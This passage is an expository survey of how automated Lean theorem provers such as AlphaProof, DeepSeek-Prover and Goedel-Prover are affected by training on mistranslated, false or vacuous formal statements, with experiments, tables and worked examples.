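Test-time reinforcement learning starts from a target, a Lean statement that AlphaProof has failed to prove. A Gemini model, shown examples from a collection of 791 pairs of problems and variants, writes new Lean statements related to the target. Some simplify or generalize it, and others propose a lemma, an analogous problem or a possible step in the proof. A program adds more variants by systematically altering the target's hypotheses and conclusion. The system discards anything that is not valid Lean and generates more variants from the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

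A copy of AlphaProof's network then trains on the target and its variants in almost the same way as before. The matchmaker still mixes attempts across many statements, and the network still learns from successful proofs and disproofs. Human examples and samples from the main training run make up 25% of the data this time. AlphaProof stops working on the target and its variants once it proves the target.

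These variants don't translate a source text, so they can't misrepresent one. Many are presumably false or trivial, since randomly altering a hypothesis can easily make a theorem so. Yet at the largest budget, this training raised the solve rate by 14.6 points on the IMO problems and 16.7 points on the Putnam problems, compared with 12 TPU hours of tree search. AlphaProof also used it at the 2024 IMO, where it solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of such training on each. One was the hardest problem in the competition, which only five human contestants solved.

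This is good evidence that practicing on one statement, even one nobody intended to pose, helps with proving another. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the variants from the effect of extra computing, which increased a thousandfold, from 12 TPU hours to 500 TPU days per problem. At the higher budget, testing on the 258 IMO problems alone used about 129,000 TPU days, more than the main training run.

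Tree search had also improved with more computing. Between 2 TPU minutes and 12 TPU hours, each tenfold increase added about 4.1 points on the IMO problems and 4.5 on the Putnam problems. Test-time training added about 4.9 and 5.6 points per tenfold increase. The real advantage of test-time training was probably larger, because gains from search alone usually shrink as problems get harder, but the published results include no tree-search run that used as much computing as test-time training.

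The system generates variants of the target problem and favours those that resemble it, so even a flawed variant is likely to involve the same objects and techniques. A mistranslation, by contrast, resembles its own source problem, which may be unrelated to the problems the prover later has to solve. Hubert and colleagues also report that both the number and the quality of the variants affected the results. Some formal statements evidently make much better practice than others, even when no translation is involved.

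### The missing comparison

AlphaProof's results suggest that a prover can learn real mathematics from a corpus with many misformalized statements. Its rising scores suggest that the total in the earlier formula for a training step was positive, but we can't tell from them whether the wrong statements added to that total or subtracted from it, so the errors may still have done harm.

AlphaProof tended to do worse in subjects where the formalizer was less accurate, which looks like damage from mistranslated statements. Both were worst at combinatorics, where AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of past IMO problems at the largest budget, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. The Putnam results follow the same pattern. The formalizer got 72.7% right in number theory, 61.9% in algebra and 54.6% in geometry, and AlphaProof solved 66.7%, 61.5% and 35.0% of the Putnam problems in those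 subjects.

Poor translations could have left AlphaProof with too little useful practice in the weaker subjects, but subjects that are hard to state in Lean are often also hard to prove things about in Lean. At the 2024 IMO, the team's experts failed to formalize one of the two combinatorics problems on the first day. The formalizer, which the team tried separately, correctly translated only the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve. AlphaProof worked from the experts' statements throughout, so bad machine translations in the test did not cause its failures on the combinatorics problems. Three successes and two failures are too few to show whether bad translations in training had left it unprepared.

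A controlled experiment could show whether misformalized statements help or harm training. It would train two copies of the same network with equal computing, one on all the translations of a set of source problems and the other only on those that passed a reliable faithfulness check. A third copy, trained on a random sample the same size as the checked set, would show whether any difference came from the quality of the statements or their number. Hubert and colleagues report no such experiment, which would be very expensive at AlphaProof's scale because each training run takes 80,000 TPU days.

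DeepMind has since built on general-purpose models. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, whose basic agent runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that draft proofs and revise them using Lean's error messages. Such an agent draws on extensive mathematical knowledge from its general training, so its results would be even weaker evidence about the effect of mistranslated statements. A more practical way to measure that effect is to compare smaller provers, which researchers have the compute to retrain on different statements.

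## Do provers trained on better statements prove more?

Several teams have trained similar provers on different sets of statements and compared the results, but they did so to justify a filter, a formalizer or a new dataset, not to measure the effect of mistranslation. In every case, something besides faithfulness also changed. The filters mix several criteria. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) lists quality scores from a model, checks for contradictory hypotheses, and judgments of whether a whole statement is faithful. A prover that improves after filtering may have gained from harder problems, fewer contradictions or better translations.

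### Early gains from rough translations

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues used Codex, a language model for code, to translate 3,908 school competition problems from the MATH collection into the language of Isabelle, a proof checker older than Lean. Of the translations, 3,363 had valid syntax. They checked 150 translations by hand and found that 38 (25.3%) were perfect. Because some of the 150 had syntax errors, the share of perfect translations among the 3,363 was probably closer to 30%. Most failures came from matching an informal idea to the wrong formal definition. For example, Codex often failed to connect "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's function for a maximum.

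A small prover then went through two rounds of expert iteration on the 3,363 statements. It proved 782 of them in the first round and 1,011 in the second. Its success rate on the miniF2F test problems rose from 29.9% to 34.0% and then to 35.2%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 29.6%, but that was the previous record, set by Polu and colleagues' prover.) The prover therefore solved 13 more of the 244 test problems, a gain of 5.3 points, after training on a corpus in which about 70% of the statements had some flaw.

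This shows that a prover can improve by training on a very poor corpus, but not that the flawed statements helped. Only proved statements entered the training data, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,011 were faithful. They also mixed the new proofs with existing formal mathematics and don't report retraining on the existing mathematics alone. The subject matter also suited the test unusually well, since miniF2F takes 260 of its 488 problems from MATH. Some of the gain may have come from practising competition algebra instead of library theorems.

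### High-rated and low-rated statements in DeepSeek-Prover

Xin and colleagues came closer to testing statement quality directly. They used one 7-billion-parameter model as both formalizer and prover, and taught it to formalize using Mathlib statements paired with GPT-4's descriptions of them in ordinary language. The model translated 869,659 problems and rated each resulting statement as excellent, good, above average, fair or poor. The team dropped statements rated fair or poor, as well as those whose hypotheses the model could show to be contradictory. They estimated that at least 20% of the remaining 712,073 statements, or more than 140,000, were still incorrect. To produce training data, they searched simultaneously for a proof and a disproof of each remaining statement.

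To check the ratings, Xin and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on proofs of high-rated statements and, separately, on what they describe as an equal amount of proof data from low-rated ones. The table gives the miniF2F results at pass@128 for these two models, the base model without this fine-tuning, and a model trained on Mathlib.

| Training data | Test problems | Validation problems |
|---|---|---|
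| None (base model) | 27.5% | 25.4% |
| Mathlib | 31.2% | 30.3% |
| Statements rated fair or poor | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Statements rated above average or better | 42.6% | 48.8% |

The prover trained on high-rated statements proved 11 more test problems and 18 more validation problems. Luck is a less likely explanation because the prover did better on both sets, but the paper gives only one result for each kind of training data.

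The ratings, however, had little to do with faithfulness. The model judged whether a statement would interest the Lean community, using the criteria listed in its prompt: relevance to current research, complexity and depth, links to other disciplines, the community's needs, and innovativeness. It saw only the Lean statement, which it had to describe in ordinary language, so it could not compare the statement with an original problem.

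Xin and colleagues introduced the ratings because many of their translations were too simple. Some of these were presumably weakened statements, like the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped, so the filter may have removed some bad translations. But it would also remove faithful translations of easy exercises, and the minimum version of the extreme value theorem should score as well as the original. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on harder or richer statements than for training on more faithful ones. This is compatible with the AlphaProof team's view that a statement can be useful whether or not it is faithful.

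The model trained on low-rated statements also scored 6.9 points higher on the test problems than the one trained on Mathlib, even though people wrote Mathlib's theorems directly in Lean and the pipeline had rejected the low-rated statements. The two training sets may differ greatly in size. The Mathlib data had 0.238 billion tokens and the autoformalized data in the same table had 3.108 billion, but the paper gives no token count for the low-rated set. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because a model trained on only 10,000 of the synthetic proofs scored 32.0% on the test, slightly more than the Mathlib model. Translated competition problems resemble miniF2F much more closely than library theorems do, and that resemblance may matter more than how carefully the statements were written.

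The paper's tables are also hard to reconcile. The model trained on high-rated statements has exactly the same two scores as the model trained on the 3.108 billion tokens of autoformalized data. If they are the same model, the equal amount of low-rated data would also have to be about 3.1 billion tokens. But the filters removed only 157,586 statements and kept 712,073, so it is hard to see where that much low-rated data came from unless the team generated many more statements or proofs for the comparison. If they are different models, the identical scores are an unlikely coincidence.

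A second discrepancy is more serious. At pass@128, the model from the last round of training scored 46.3% on the test problems, but a model trained on the full set of 8,066,621 proofs scored only 40.2%. The paper doesn't explain this 6.1-point gap, which is larger than the 4.5-point advantage of the high-rated statements. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, some training difference that the paper doesn't describe had a larger effect than the ratings did.

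### Goedel-Prover's test of faithfulness

*Goedel-Prover* describes a pipeline that did compare each translation with its source. The team trained two formalizers from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Formalizer A learned from Lean Workbook, a collection of problems paired with Lean statements, and formalizer B learned from about 170,000 translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each formalizer translated every problem eight times. Translations had to compile, and another language model then judged four times whether each one captured all the assumptions, conditions and goals of the original. The team kept translations rated appropriate in at least two of the four judgments, then for each problem picked one at random from those remaining from each formalizer.

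This process produced 1.64 million statements from 928,000 problems. The team added 140,000 from Lean Workbook and ran expert iteration on the whole collection. They eventually released proofs for more than 800,000 of the 1.64 million.

To test whether two formalizers are better than one, they trained provers on statements from A, from B and from both. The table gives each prover's success rate on miniF2F, on ProofNet, and on NuminaTest, a set of 250 problems held out from the translated statements.

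| Source of translated statements | miniF2F | ProofNet | NuminaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalizer A | 56.5% | 13.8% | 59.6% |
| Formalizer B | 56.2% | 15.2% | 60.0% |
| Both | 57.6% | 15.2% | 61.2% |

*Goedel-Prover* attributes the advantage of using both formalizers to their different styles of writing Lean. But two formalizers also supply about twice as many statements as one, and the paper doesn't mention matching the number of statements. In a separate experiment, average performance on the three benchmarks rose steadily as the set of training statements grew, so quantity alone could account for the gain.

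The comparison between A and B is more informative about faithfulness. A single translation passed the faithfulness test 48% of the time for A and 80% for B. The filter discards the failures, but a fallible judge lets more errors through when more of its input is wrong. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the judge accepted 95% of faithful translations and 20% of unfaithful ones, it would accept 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) of a formalizer's translations, where p is the share that are faithful. A's pass rate of 48% would then mean that p is about 0.37 and that about 26% of the accepted translations are wrong. For B, p would be 0.80, and only 5% of the accepted translations would be wrong.

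Yet the two provers performed almost equally well. Their averages over the three benchmarks were 43.3% for A and 43.8% for B, even though B also had about 125,000 more statements. This difference is smaller than the 0.7-point uncertainty that the paper reports for a single miniF2F score. If A's surviving statements did contain several times as many errors, those errors did little measurable harm. But this conclusion depends on how often the judge was wrong, which the experiment doesn't show.

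### Two translations that were false

*Goedel-Prover* illustrates the difference in style with two problems. For each problem, the prover proved one formalizer's translation but failed all 16 attempts at the other's. Both of the unproved translations are false as printed, although the paper presents all four as reasonable.

In one source problem, the goal is to prove that if the function f(x) = 2^|x| + 3x² + ax + 1 is even, then a = 0. Formalizer B used a in the formula for f and only afterwards declared a as a real number. Lean's default settings allow this but treat the two a's as different variables. The a in the conclusion is then unconnected with f, so the statement means that every real number equals zero as long as some function of this form is even. Formalizer A declared a first, and the prover proved its version in 14 of 16 attempts.

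The other problem asks for a proof that 0 < x < 1 when the base-10 logarithm of x is a negative real number. Formalizer A used Lean's real logarithm, which gives a negative number the logarithm of its absolute value. So x = −1/2 has a negative logarithm but does not lie between 0 and 1. Formalizer B wrote x as 10^a with a < 0, so x must be positive. The prover proved this version in 5 of 16 attempts.

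These examples suggest another reason why two formalizers might beat one. As with AlphaProof's many translations per problem, a second version gives the prover another chance when the first is false. The apparent benefit of varied style may therefore come partly from having more faithful statements, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### How much wrong material got through

Many errors survived the faithfulness test. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people examined a sample of the original collection's unsolved problems and found that over 80% were incorrectly formalized. About 710,000 of the 1.64 million translated statements still had no proof after the last round that *Goedel-Prover* reports. If the 80% applies to all of them, about 570,000 were wrong, or 35% of all translated statements, not counting any errors among the proved ones.

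Those statements had no proofs, so they used computing time but never entered the training data. Making 16 attempts at each of the 1.78 million statements took 64 GPUs about six hours, or 384 GPU-hours, while one pass of training on the resulting proofs took 48 GPU-hours. The 570,000 wrong statements made up 32% of the collection, so attempts at them would have used about 123 GPU-hours each time the team ran the full set. That is more than twice the GPU time of the training pass, not counting the 8,000 processors that checked the proofs.

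The proved statements did shape the prover, but the check of unsolved problems doesn't give an error rate for them. Since none of them is false, they could have a much lower error rate than the whole collection and still include the weakened and vacuous statements most likely to teach the prover bad habits.

### When careful statements lowered the score

Another experiment in *Goedel-Prover* added about 104,000 human-written examples from Mathlib to the training data. These theorems weren't translated from a problem set, so they contain no mistranslations. The prover's score on ProofNet rose from 13.3% to 15.6%, but its score on miniF2F fell from 56.6% to 54.1%. ProofNet relies on the same abstract definitions as Mathlib, while miniF2F consists mostly of competition problems that need few definitions and longer arguments. The subject of the training data affected the two scores in opposite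 directions, even though the added examples were highly reliable.

The difficulty of the training statements also has a separate effect. After the main training, the team ran reinforcement learning on sets of statements with different pass rates and measured performance on miniF2F.

| Pass rates of the statements used | Number of statements | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 1/4 | 30,000 | 58.2% |
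| Above 0, up to 1/2 | 62,000 | 60.4% |
| Above 0, up to 3/4 | 115,000 | 59.8% |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 200,000 | 59.2% |

Going from the hardest set to the next one raised the score by 2.2 points, and adding still more statements, most of them easier, then lowered it slightly. All four sets came from the same pool of translations, so a filter that happens to shift the mix of difficulties could change a prover's score by a couple of points without improving any translation. Most of the differences that researchers have attributed to better statements are about that size.

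### Better filters in later systems

Lin and colleagues built a better formalizer to address the errors in the earlier collection. They started with 50,000 translations by Claude Sonnet 4, each with its reasoning, then trained in rounds on translations that passed Lean's syntax check and a language model's check of their meaning. On 300 olympiad-level problems, the new formalizer produced 228 acceptable translations, compared with 161 for Kimina-Autoformalizer, another open model.

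They also had a language model generate easier and harder variants of existing problems and ran these through a stricter filter. The formalizer translated each variant twice, and a small model checked three times whether each translation matched its source. Translations that passed a majority of these checks went to a larger model, which judged each one four times for correctness and difficulty. To avoid losing hard problems, the team discarded a statement as too simple only if all four judgments agreed. When a statement appeared incorrect, they added its negation to the training set instead.

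The resulting provers were far stronger. The 8-billion-parameter version solved 84.6% of miniF2F at pass@32, compared with 57.6% for the original Goedel-Prover, but the statements were only one of many changes. The new prover started from a different base model, reasoned at length before writing a proof, learned to correct its mistakes from Lean's error messages, and trained on proofs from the much larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Lin and colleagues tested the contributions of error messages, earlier reasoning, reinforcement learning and model averaging, but not the statement filter, so we can't tell how much of the 27-point improvement came from better translations.

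Other developers also change several things at once. During the training of *Seed-Prover* (2025), the predecessor of Seed-Prover 1.5, the difficulty and quality of the problems and the maximum length of the prover's output all increased. *Pythagoras-Prover* describes a filter that translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language and discards the statement if the translation conflicts with the source. The team then created variants of the remaining statements and trained on the prover's own proofs of them without checking each proof in Lean. Lean accepted 87.8% of a sample of 2,000. As with AlphaProof's variants, any benefit from these variants is evidence about extra practice rather than better translation.

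*Mathesis* (2025) isolated the effect of the formalizer, but only at test time. Its experiments gave miniF2F problems in ordinary language to a formalizer and passed the result to a prover. With 32 attempts, the original Goedel-Prover succeeded on 26.6% of the problems when a formalizer called Herald translated them, and on 49.6% when Kimina's did. Translation quality matters a great deal when a system has to solve a problem stated in words, but the experiments did not test what the prover would have learned from training on either formalizer's output.

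### Geometry statements that were about half wrong

*Euclean* (2026) reports one of the few recent training experiments on a corpus with a measured error rate. It describes a system that translates plane geometry into Lean, where statements must spell out facts that a diagram would normally supply. For example, "triangle ABC" needs a hypothesis that the three points don't lie on one line. The system produced 177,597 statements from NuminaMath and 768 from Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems.

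Graduate students checked translations of 180 of the harder Omni-MATH problems. The first translation was faithful for 88 of them (48.9%), and at least one of five translations was faithful for 132 (73.3%). A separate check of 100 randomly sampled problems used Harmonic's prover Aristotle. The team set aside statements that Aristotle refuted, that had obvious counterexamples, or that mistranslation had made trivial. Aristotle proved 25 of the rest and left 19 unresolved, so 56 of the 100 were false or trivial.

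In the training experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 attempted each of the 177,597 statements once and proved 13.6% of them. After it was trained on those proofs, its pass rate on the same statements was 15.1%. Training DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B in a similar way on half of the corpus raised its pass rate on that half from 13.4% to 15.0%.

These gains are weak evidence of the dataset's quality, although *Euclean* cites them in support of it. The provers had already seen proofs of some of the test statements, and a large share of them were probably wrong. A prover could raise its score by getting better at geometry or at proving statements that a mistranslation had made easy. The paper doesn't report separate results for faithful and unfaithful statements.

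The results on the 768 Omni-MATH statements are more useful because the provers did not train on them. Goedel-Prover-V2's pass@1 on these statements rose from 6.90% to 7.68%, or six more problems. A formalizer translated these statements too, so some of the six may also be mistranslations. At best, the experiment shows that training on a corpus in which roughly half the statements are wrong can produce a small gain. No comparison group trained on more faithful translations, so the experiment can't show whether better statements would have produced a larger gain.

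### What a cleaner experiment would need

No published experiment seems to have varied faithfulness while holding difficulty and quantity fixed. The comparison of Goedel-Prover's two formalizers is perhaps the closest, but it filtered both sets of statements, which differed in size, and did not measure how many errors remained.

A cleaner experiment could use the many translations that such pipelines already produce for each problem. For every source problem, researchers would choose one faithful and one unfaithful translation that an existing prover solves about equally often. They would then train one copy of a base model on proofs of the faithful statements and another on proofs of the unfaithful ones. The two training sets would match in source problems, number of statements and difficulty, so a consistent difference in performance would be much easier to attribute to faithfulness.

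This design would test something narrower than whether developers should filter their data. Like a pass-rate filter, it would leave out false statements and most trivial ones. If the two copies performed equally well, a developer might still save a lot of computing by removing false statements. To decide whether to filter, a developer would need to compare the whole corpus with its filtered part, taking into account the resources the filter uses.

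The effect could also be small and hard to detect. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 synthetic proofs raised the base model's miniF2F score by only about 4.5 points. If faithful translations accounted for a quarter of that gain, the difference between the two copies would be about three test problems. To detect a difference that small, researchers would need several training runs for each copy and a much larger set of human-checked test problems.

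Finding out which training statements are faithful is harder than getting enough computing power, since a training pass on Goedel-Prover's full set of proofs takes only four GPUs and half a day. If the later human check is representative, the language model that judged Goedel-Prover's translations accepted hundreds of thousands of wrong ones. A reliable experiment would therefore probably need people to compare several thousand pairs of Lean statements with the original problems.

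## What does a prover learn from a false statement?

A prover that searches only for proofs learns almost nothing from a false statement. The search can't succeed, so it runs until its budget is gone. Xin and colleagues estimated that at least a fifth of their filtered statements were wrong, and they considered these failed searches a major cause of delay. They therefore searched for disproofs as well. The negation of a false statement is true, so the prover can prove it and learn from the proof.

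### Two searches for each statement

DeepSeek-Prover searches for a proof of each statement and, separately, for a proof of its negation, with the same limit on attempts for each search. Both searches stop as soon as either succeeds, because a proof of one shows that the other has no proof. DeepSeek-Prover then adds the proof to its training data, whether it proves the statement or its negation.

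An example with invented numbers shows when this saves compute. Suppose the limit is 128 attempts per search, one statement in five is false, and each attempt on the provable side has a one-in-eight chance of success. A prover that only looks for proofs averages 8 attempts on a true statement and makes all 128 on a false one, or 32 per statement overall. With two searches, one for a proof and one for a disproof, it makes about 16 attempts on either kind. But a statement that neither search can settle takes 256 attempts instead of 128. With these numbers, the second search adds more attempts than it saves if more than a ninth of all statements stay undecided.

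In practice the undecided share can be far higher. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, tried to prove or disprove the 82,275 translated problems in Lean-Workbook-Plus. They proved 10,880 (13.1%), disproved 3,195 (3.9%) and left 83% undecided. The undecided statements took 98.5% of the processor time, an average of 7.4 hours each, compared with 34 minutes for a settled one. To limit this waste, the team had first searched for at most 50 seconds per problem, removed the problems this settled, and raised the limit in later rounds to as much as an hour. Eventually they searched only the half of the remaining statements that another model rated most likely to be solvable.

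Still, disproofs made up 23% of everything the system settled, so they added a good deal of training material.

AlphaProof chooses at random whether to prove or disprove a statement on each attempt, and it never retries a statement it has disproved. A false statement therefore usually provides one disproof to learn from, while a true one can provide several proofs before AlphaProof lowers its priority. Disproofs may have influenced AlphaProof less than the number of false statements in its corpus would suggest.

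### Negating the whole statement

Suppose a problem says that x² ≥ x for every real number x ≥ 1, and the formalizer writes x > 0 by mistake:

∀x, x > 0 → x² ≥ x.

This is false, and its negation is

∃x, x > 0 ∧ x² < x.

The negation replaces "for all" with "there exists", keeps the hypothesis, and negates the conclusion. To prove it, the prover can give x = 1/2 and check that 1/2 > 0 and 1/4 < 1/2. Disproving a claim about all numbers usually means finding and verifying a counterexample like this.

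If the prover keeps "for every x > 0" and negates only the conclusion, x² ≥ x, it gets the claim that x² < x for every positive x, which fails at x = 2. Neither this claim nor the original has a proof, so both searches would run to their limits. This mistake is easy to make in Lean because, partway through a proof, the proof state lists x and x > 0 as assumptions and only x² ≥ x as the goal.

AlphaProof's disproof operation avoids this. According to Hubert and colleagues, it first moves every assumption back into the goal, which restores the full statement with its quantifiers. It then applies an axiom that replaces the goal with its negation, and simplifies the quantifiers. The axiom is unsound, since it lets anyone who has refuted a statement conclude that the statement is true. AlphaProof uses it only to switch from proving the statement to disproving it, and its final check would reject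 a disproof that relied on the axiom.

Xin and colleagues write their two searches as Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P, where Γ stands for the assumptions. Read literally, the second search negates only the conclusion, so it would fail to disprove any statement that is false in some cases but not all, such as the extreme value theorem without the assumption that the set is non-empty. The notation may be shorthand for negating the whole statement.

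Some disproofs require a general argument instead of a counterexample. For example, if a formalizer produces the false claim that some integer has a square equal to 2, the prover has to prove that no integer does. A false statement of this kind gives the prover much the same practice as an ordinary theorem.

### Refuting wrong answers at the 2024 IMO

Four of the five problems that AlphaProof attempted at the 2024 IMO required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers for each, many of them wrong, so that the right one would probably be among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It refuted 99% of the wrong answers to P1, 98% of those to P2 and 7% of those to P6.

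The last figure may be so low because wrong answers to P6 are harder to refute than wrong answers to P1, though Hubert and colleagues don't explain it. P1 asks for the real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The right answer is the even integers. A candidate such as "all integers" can be refuted with a little arithmetic, because at α = 1 and n = 2 the sum is 3, which is not a multiple of 2. P6 asks for the smallest integer c such that a certain expression never takes more than c different values, and the right answer is 2. To refute the candidate 5, AlphaProof would have to prove that a smaller limit works, which is a large part of the original problem.

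These results show that AlphaProof could quickly refute false statements with simple counterexamples, but not how much of that skill came from misformalized statements. The team had also inserted plausible answers into some of the training problems. Any wrong answers would have produced false statements that resembled the IMO candidates much more than typical mistranslations do. AlphaProof may also have used techniques it learned from ordinary proofs. The team would have needed a version trained without disproofs to separate these sources, and they don't report one.

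Refutation can also help a prover in the middle of a proof. A system that plans a long proof proposes lemmas, and a false lemma wastes search just as a false training statement does. The system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) abandons a goal as unprovable only after checking that a counterexample satisfies every hypothesis and violates the conclusion. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the model judges whether a lemma is provable. This takes less compute, but a wrong judgment can discard a lemma the proof needs.

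### What training on counterexamples adds

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Learning to Disprove*. They took theorems with known proofs, deleted a hypothesis that the proof used, and set the task of finding a counterexample to the remaining statement. Formalizers often drop hypotheses too, so these problems resemble many misformalized statements that are false. The method produced about 575,000 problems, some of which have no counterexample because a theorem can remain true without a hypothesis that one proof used.

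Li and colleagues used expert iteration to train one model to propose counterexamples and another to write the Lean proofs. They then swapped the trained and original versions to see which model's training produced the gain. The table gives pass@1 on generated problems held out from training and on 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples.

| Model proposing counterexamples | Model writing proofs | Held-out generated problems | Textbook problems |
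|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 26.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained | Original | 30.9% | 15.2% |
| Original | Trained | 47.2% | 19.1% |
| Trained | Trained | 49.8% | 20.9% |

Most of the gain came from the model that writes proofs. Training seems to have taught it to prove existence statements in Lean, while the other model became only slightly better at guessing what to try.

The trained pair also did better than the best existing prover on 3,000 machine-translated statements that were supposed to be unprovable. It refuted 174 on the first attempt and 313 within nine attempts, while the existing prover refuted 111 and 249. About 90% remained unrefuted, but some of those may be true, since Li and colleagues acknowledge inaccuracies in the benchmark.

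A more awkward problem is that the experiment's own training problems may have been misformalized. In an example from an earlier draft, the original theorem concluded that x(14) ≠ 523. A counterexample therefore needs x(14) = 523, but the prompt asked the model for a sequence with x(14) ≠ 523. The current paper corrects the example but doesn't say whether the training problems had the same mistake. If they did, the models were trained to find examples that agreed with a theorem instead of counterexamples to it. The gains on textbook problems would then be evidence that training on misformalized problems can help.

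All of these tests require counterexamples. They don't measure whether the training also helps with ordinary theorems, such as those in miniF2F, so they provide little evidence on whether false statements make a better prover overall.

Goedel-Prover-V2 uses negations more broadly. When a proof attempt fails, Lin and colleagues extract the subgoals it left unsolved and turn them into new training statements. Some of these may be false, so they also add the negation of each subgoal. When a language model judges a generated statement incorrect, they keep only its negation, so a wrong judgment replaces a true statement with a false one.

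The results give no sign that this made Goedel-Prover-V2 unusually good at refutation. In Li and colleagues' test, it refuted 63 of the 3,000 statements on the first attempt, while Leanabell-Prover refuted 111, though the two provers differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-Prover, AlphaProof, InternLM2.5-StepProver and Goedel-Prover-V2 were all trained on disproofs, but none of their papers reports results from training without disproofs.

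### Too easy or too hard to refute

Provers probably learn very little from many disproofs. If a translation fails to exclude zero or the empty set, the formal statement is false in exactly that case, and the prover can refute it without using the intended mathematics. For example, in *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose model with access to Lean on a collection of formalized research conjectures. The model found a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous and deep claim about the shape of spaces, because that version lacked a hypothesis.

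*MPS-Prover* (2025) describes a filter that removes every theorem provable in three steps or fewer, about 40% of the initial training data, on the grounds that such proofs rely on a few elementary tactics. A disproof that gives zero as the counterexample and then simplifies would rarely survive that filter. Such disproofs may also be repetitive. A corpus like AlphaProof's, with 80 translations per problem, could contain many statements that lack the same condition, and the second disproof adds little to the first. Li and colleagues' models stopped improving after about half a pass through their generated problems, and they took this as a sign that much of the data was redundant.

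Other false statements are too hard to refute. Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers. In 1966 a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Lean can check this equation almost instantly, but a prover that has to guess the numbers could search for a very long time. The statement adds nothing to training until the prover finds them.

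Wu, Huang and colleagues expect their undecided statements to have longer proofs that more search would find. That may be true of some, but when people checked a sample of the statements that Goedel-Prover had failed to prove, over 80% were mistranslated. If Lean-Workbook-Plus is similar, much of the 21,000 processor-days used on undecided statements went to mistranslated problems, and checking the translations first might have been more useful.

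## What does a prover learn from a vacuous or weakened statement?

A false statement gives a prover at most a disproof to learn from, but vacuous and weakened statements have proofs, often short ones, which enter the training data alongside proofs of faithful statements. Provers solve easy statements first, so vacuous and weakened statements can account for a much larger share of the collected proofs than of the original statements.

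### Deriving False from the hypotheses

In Xin and colleagues' vacuous statement about an angle θ, the impossible hypothesis h₀ includes the claim that z² = −1 for every complex number z. The other hypothesis is tan θ = 2√3, and the conclusion is θ = 5π/3. The tangent of 5π/3 is −√3, so the statement would be false without h₀ and can be proved only because h₀ is impossible.

Xin and colleagues expose the contradiction by keeping the hypotheses and replacing the conclusion with False, which can be proved only from conflicting assumptions. DeepSeek-Prover's proof is one line, `by simpa using h₀ 1`. The term `h₀ 1` applies h₀ to z = 1, and the tactic `simpa` simplifies the result, which includes 1² = −1, to False.

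To filter out vacuous statements, DeepSeek-Prover tries to derive False from the hypotheses of each translated statement and discards the statement if it succeeds. Since Lean checks the derivation, the filter never removes a statement whose hypotheses are consistent.

Some contradictions take more work to find. In another of the paper's examples, the problem is to prove that D² = 154, where D is the determinant of a matrix with top row a, b, c. The translation assumes that the determinant equals the same D for all non-zero a, b and c. The determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 when all three are 1 and 12 when a is changed to 2, so the prover has to compare the determinant at two sets of values to find the contradiction. The paper's suggested correction makes D the determinant for the given a, b and c, but that version is false, since D² is 169 when all three are 1.

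### What the filter misses

If the prover fails to derive False, the hypotheses may be consistent, or the contradiction may be too hard for it to find. The developer can't tell which, and a long search is impractical because most statements contain no contradiction. The later search for a proof usually gets more compute. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of finding a contradiction, and the filter makes 8 attempts while the proof search makes up to 128. The filter then misses the contradiction 66% of the time, and the proof search almost always finds it. DeepSeek-Prover's filter improves over training because the team repeats the whole process with each new version of the model, but this gap between the filter and the proof search can remain in every round.

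The filter also misses some vacuous statements, however strong the prover is. One of Xin and colleagues' examples of successful translation concerns the function f(x) = x³ − ax − 1. The statement is that if, for every x, f(x) ≤ 0 implies x < −1 or x > 1, then a = 3. But f(0) = −1 for every a, so the condition always fails at x = 0 and the statement is vacuous. (The source problem, as printed, has the same flaw, so the formalizer didn't introduce it.) The impossible condition is written as part of the conclusion, so the filter deletes it when it replaces the conclusion with False. The only hypothesis left is the definition of f, which is consistent.

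*Beyond LLM Judge* describes a test that runs on the finished proof instead, replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The test needs no search, since the prover has already found the contradiction, so it is well suited to cleaning a set of training proofs. But it misses proofs that manipulate the conclusion before exploiting a contradiction. The proof about x³ − ax − 1 begins by moving the impossible condition out of the conclusion, and that step would fail on a placeholder. Moving all such conditions into the hypotheses before running either test would fix this problem.

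People also write contradictory hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an earlier version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. To express that a sequence has smallest period N, the Lean statement denies that any smaller number is a period. This is presumably contradictory because the smaller numbers include zero, and every sequence repeats after zero steps. A standard simplification tactic exposes the contradiction.

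### The f-for-g statement

The statement with f written in place of g, which Bailey noticed in 2022, was one of 327 training problems that people had formalized for Polu and colleagues' prover. The prover attempted each problem eight times per round and eventually proved 100 of them.

The original problem is to find a + b, given f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, with a ≠ b and f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = b − a. Expanding the left side gives a² − b² + b − a, so a² = b², and since a and b differ, a + b = 0. The solver has to compose two functions, simplify the result and factor a difference of squares.

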